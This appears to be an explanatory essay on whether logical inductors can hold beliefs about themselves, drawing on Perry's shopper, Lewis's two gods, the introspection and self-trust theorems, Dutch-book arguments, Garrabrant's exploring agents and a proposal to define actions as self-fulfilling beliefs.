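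Demski agreed that there is a philosophical problem, but he didn't think it needed to delay research. He regards the inductor as a mathematical object, and its beliefs about itself as sentences that refer to that object. He admitted that one can still ask whether such sentences really refer to the inductor, but set that question aside for the time being. Bunthut answered that the point was never meant to decide their argument, and granted that inductors seem to reason virtuously whether or not they understand that they do. Bunthut added that whether one can set the problem aside depends on what one wants to do next.

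### The shopper and the two gods

The philosopher John Perry gave the standard example of this kind of ignorance in 1979. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the customer whose sack was leaking. The trail got thicker as he kept circling the same shelves, and eventually he realised that the sack was in his own trolley.

Perry believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. But he did not yet have the belief he would express by saying "I am making a mess". A fuller description would not have helped, because he could have believed that the only bearded philosopher in a supermarket west of the Mississippi was making a mess and still walked on, not realising that he fitted the description. Only the belief he would express with "I" explains why he stopped to deal with the sack.

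David Lewis took the argument further in the same year. He imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each still has something to learn even though he knows every true proposition. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Perry came to ascribe to himself the property of having a torn sack, and someone who believes that it rained ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it rained. Philosophers call beliefs that are essentially about oneself *de se*.

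A logical inductor assigns credences to sentences of arithmetic, which has no word for "I". The sentence "Program A gives this sentence a credence above 0.7" picks out a reasoner by description, as "the only bearded philosopher" does. The inductor could become certain of every provable fact about every program, and none of those facts would amount to "I am program A". If *de se* beliefs have to be sentences to which the inductor can assign credences, Bunthut is right simply because the inductor's language has no "I".

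But a belief about oneself need not be a sentence. Someone who ducks when a ball flies at her head has registered that it is coming towards her, even if she has no time to think "I". An inductor might likewise set prices in a way that treats one program's prices as its own, without having a sentence that expresses this.

### What the proofs can tell apart

Neither Bunthut nor Demski checked the claim against how the introspection and self-trust theorems work, so the comparison below is an interpretation of the mathematics that neither has endorsed. It supports Bunthut on one point and Demski on another.

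Suppose the inductor is running program A, and a differently written program, B, always computes the same prices, though perhaps nobody can prove that it does. Any claim about today's price that is true of A is also true of B, and the deductive process can eventually prove both claims by running the programs. So a trader who profits from underpriced claims about A could profit in the same way from underpriced claims about B. The introspection theorem therefore holds for B's prices as well as A's, and the inductor's credences don't identify A as the program that is running.

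A computer fault illustrates the same point. Suppose the machine runs A but misprints one price on day 100. Traders then traded at the prices output by a different program, A with an exception for day 100. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. The two programs output the same prices from day 101 onwards, so in the long run the inductor is equally well informed about both.

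The comparison with other inductors is less favourable to Bunthut. Let C be a logical inductor whose prices differ from A's. Traders in A's market can see A's current prices as they trade, but they would have to compute C's, which generally takes much longer than an efficient trader has. A's market can therefore be nearly certain of its own price for a difficult sentence but unsure of C's price that day. A would lose most of this advantage if the deductive process supplied C's prices at the start of each day.

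Another advantage would remain, because traders can resell shares in A's market but not in C's. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentence. If A's price for it were 0.3 today and would predictably rise to 0.6, a trader could buy at 30 cents and later sell at 60, although nobody will ever prove the sentence. An inductor can't let traders keep finding such opportunities. But if A's price has settled at 0.3 and C's at 0.6, a trader in A's market can't profit from knowing C's price. A share bought for 30 cents in A's market will still sell for 30 cents, and the deductive process will never make it worth $1. A's price can therefore stay at 0.3 forever, even if the inductor knows C's price exactly.

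Demski similarly says elsewhere that nothing guarantees trust between two different logical inductors, however much more thinking time one of them has had. He expects them to come to trust each other on questions where both get enough feedback, though he relies on an unpublished theorem for this. He sees no reason for one inductor to defer to another on sentences that the axioms leave undecided. The self-trust theorem also covers these sentences, so an inductor trusts its own later prices on questions where it need not trust another inductor's.

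So an inductor treats one sequence of prices differently from all others, but it doesn't single out one program, since A and B produce the same sequence. This is a little like the sense of posture that Fogelin used against BonJour. Someone can feel that her legs are apart without first perceiving a pair of legs and working out whose they are, because her nerves carry signals only from her own limbs. Similarly, the traders respond to the prices they receive without having to identify whose prices they are.

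If self-identification means believing that a described procedure is one's own, this falls short of it. According to Demski, an inductor trusts itself as mathematically defined, but it doesn't have the same trust in what the computer running it will believe tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation. An inductor could know a great deal about A's later prices without knowing whether any particular machine will output them.

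### Avoiding Dutch books without looking for them

Bunthut also doubted that a process could avoid every Dutch book against it without knowing where they are. Demski answered that the logical induction algorithm does this, but said he wasn't sure what Bunthut meant. Bunthut explained that the process must not do anything that looks like searching for Dutch books against itself. One easy way to manage this is to treat everything as independent of everything else and never update, but Bunthut dismissed that as a trivial stupidity.

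Imagine a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/2 every day, independently of all other days. Whatever the record so far, the Bayesian rule requires her to keep her credence in rain tomorrow at 1/2, so the sailor's Dutch book doesn't work on her. After a thousand wet days she will still sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. A bookmaker who buys one each day has done very well so far, but he could lose 50 cents tomorrow, so he has no guaranteed profit and therefore no Dutch book.

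The logical induction criterion is harder to satisfy, because it also forbids profits that nobody could have guaranteed in advance. Suppose a deductive process reported the weather as well as theorems. A trader could set aside $10, buy one ticket a day and stop if the money ran out. It could never lose more than $10. If it rained every day, its gains would grow without limit, so the forecaster would not be a logical inductor.

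In mathematics, treating everything as independent doesn't even prevent ordinary Dutch books. Suppose a reasoner gives sentences A and B a credence of 0.5 each and "A and B" a credence of 0.25, although B follows from A. A bookmaker can sell her a $1 ticket on A for 50 cents and buy a $1 ticket on "A and B" from her for 25 cents. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so he keeps 25 cents. To avoid this, she would have to notice that A and B are connected.

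Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm avoids exploitation very differently. Each day it runs a growing list of traders with limited budgets, combines their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined orders could gain at most a tiny amount, however the open questions turn out. This certainly looks like searching for ways to exploit the prices, so the algorithm is not an example of what Bunthut had in mind.

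But the search is part of the algorithm, not of the inductor's beliefs. The inductor need not have any credence about whether a given trader could exploit it, or about whether the prices that trader would exploit are its own. The algorithm adjusts a list of numbers until the combined trades stop being profitable. The inductor doesn't need to understand why this protects the market, though its designers had to, since the criterion was the hard part.

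Demski's remark that the algorithm avoids "all" Dutch books is also a little too strong, because it is protected only against efficient traders. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, an inductor gives each possible value of such a digit a probability of about 10 percent. A trader with enough time to compute the digit could buy the right value for about ten cents, wait for the deductive process to confirm it, and repeat this with the next digit.

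### When beliefs cause actions

Perry's discovery mattered because it let him do something about the sugar. A reasoner that only makes forecasts has much less use for the thought "that is me". Garrabrant and colleagues list as a drawback that their algorithm makes no decisions, not even about what to think about. But one can build an agent that acts on an inductor's predictions, including predictions of the agent's own actions.

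Scott Garrabrant has described several such agents. In one example, the agent must go left or right each day. Going left always wins, while going right wins half the time. The agent uses the inductor to estimate its probability of winning given each direction, then chooses the direction with the higher probability.

This agent may go right every day. Suppose the inductor starts with a probability close to 0 of winning on the left and 1/2 of winning on the right. The agent goes right, so all bets about what would happen if it went left are cancelled. The traders responsible for the mistaken figure therefore never lose money, and the inductor need not correct it.

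Garrabrant's solution uses the inductor's predictions of the agent's choice. With a threshold of 1 percent, the agent follows these rules:

1. If the inductor gives less than a 1 percent chance to the agent going left today, go left.
2. If the inductor gives less than a 1 percent chance to the agent going right today, go right.
3. Otherwise, go whichever way has the higher probability of winning.

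If the agent always went right, it would become predictable, and the first rule would then make it go left. It therefore goes left often enough for the inductor to learn that left wins. After that, it goes left almost every day, and the second rule makes it go right about one day in a hundred. It wins about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an agent that always goes right.

Garrabrant agreed with a questioner that it is "pretty awful" to need a rule like this, but he knew of no better way to make an agent learn about options it would otherwise never try. The threshold can't shrink to zero at a rate that is quick to compute, because traders could then maintain a false belief on a sparse set of days when the agent never experiments. Experiments can become rarer over time, but they must still happen infinitely often on every set of days that is simple to describe.

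The programmer puts the agent's code into the sentence "the agent goes left today". Suppose she mistakenly copies a neighbouring agent's code into the first two rules instead, and this neighbour goes left half the time, unpredictably. The inductor gives each of the neighbour's options a probability of about 1/2, so neither rule ever applies, and her own agent may go right forever. Confusing the agent with its neighbour can thus halve its success. But if she had copied a different program that always makes the same choices as the agent, the rules would work normally. The agent needs a correct link between the prediction and its own behaviour, but the programmer can supply it without the agent believing anything about who it is.

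An agent's difficulty in predicting itself can also affect whether it wants to stay as it is. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski argues that an updateless agent may prefer to become a different agent, even though it always does what is best by its own prior. Demski thinks the opposite conclusion, though tempting, confuses what the agent will do with what it expects to do. An agent that can't work out its future choices may prefer to commit now to a reasonably good plan, even if it would have chosen a better one later. It may also want to become an agent that thinks for longer, since thinking can provide information that its prior lacks.

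### Actions as beliefs that come true

Garrabrant's agents come with a list of possible actions. A 2026 proposal by a researcher mentored by Richard Ngo aims to remove the need for this list. It starts with a predictor for which holding certain beliefs causes events in the world. A predictor that can learn should discover which beliefs these are. The proposal informally defines the predictor's actions as the events that happen when the predictor believes they will. The predictor's goals are outcomes that it considers likely and that depend on those beliefs.

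On this definition, a predictor could find out what it controls without recognising any program as its own. Perry might have solved his puzzle similarly, by noticing that fresh sugar appeared wherever his trolley had just been. The predictor still couldn't tell whether it was A or B, because the two programs' prices would be equally good guides to what happens. But with data about the machine, it could learn that events follow the prices the machine prints, even when they are misprints. It would then know a physical fact about itself that the mathematical definition of an inductor leaves out.

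An example with a heater shows how the definition works and what problem it faces. Suppose the inductor's price for "the heater will be on at noon" is *p*, and the heater comes on with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At a price of 0.6 the chance is about 65 percent, so buyers gain on average and drive the price up. This raises the chance further, until the price is close to 1 and the heater is almost always on. At a price of 0.4 the chance is about 35 percent, so sellers drive the price down towards 0 and the heater stays off. The inductor's belief becomes accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which price it settles on.

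A price of 0.5 would also be accurate, since the chance would then be exactly 50 percent, but the smallest error would push the price away from it. Bunthut and Demski discussed such unstable points in another exchange. Demski thinks a trader who knew the exact point and was rich enough to hold the market there would make no profit on average and would eventually go broke. Traders can profit from the stable points near 0 and 1 just by knowing roughly where they are.

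Experimenting is also harder for this kind of agent than for Garrabrant's. If the inductor is sure that the heater will stay off, the heater stays off. To find out what would happen at a high price, the inductor would have to adopt a credence that it considers wrong. Demski calls this the fundamental obstacle. Unless an agent is willing to adopt such a credence, its experiments can never confirm a self-fulfilling belief that it didn't already hold.

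Bunthut was less worried, and pointed out that if doing a handstand under the full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes would bring about utopia, nobody would ever find that out either. Demski accepted the comparison, provided that nobody would ever try the handstand. He treats the obstacle as an unfortunate fact about such agents, not a refutation of the theory.

The 2026 proposal concedes that the definition includes events we wouldn't ordinarily call actions. For example, depositors who trust a forecaster's prediction that a bank will fail may withdraw their money and make it fail, but the forecaster doesn't ruin the bank in the way that she raises her arm. The proposal suggests that drawing a statistical boundary between the agent and its surroundings, called a Markov blanket, might exclude such cases.

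The author is more troubled by another possible consequence, that an inductor would lose its agency as it approached ideal rationality. People may think of themselves as choosing only because they are uncertain how their own beliefs will develop, and an inductor's uncertainty about its beliefs shrinks as they settle in the long run. Ngo has suggested basing choice instead on an earlier theory, probabilistic logic, whose reasoners always remain infinitesimally uncertain about their own beliefs. The proof that such reasoners exist allows many different self-consistent sets of beliefs, and the author hopes that a theory of choice can use this freedom.
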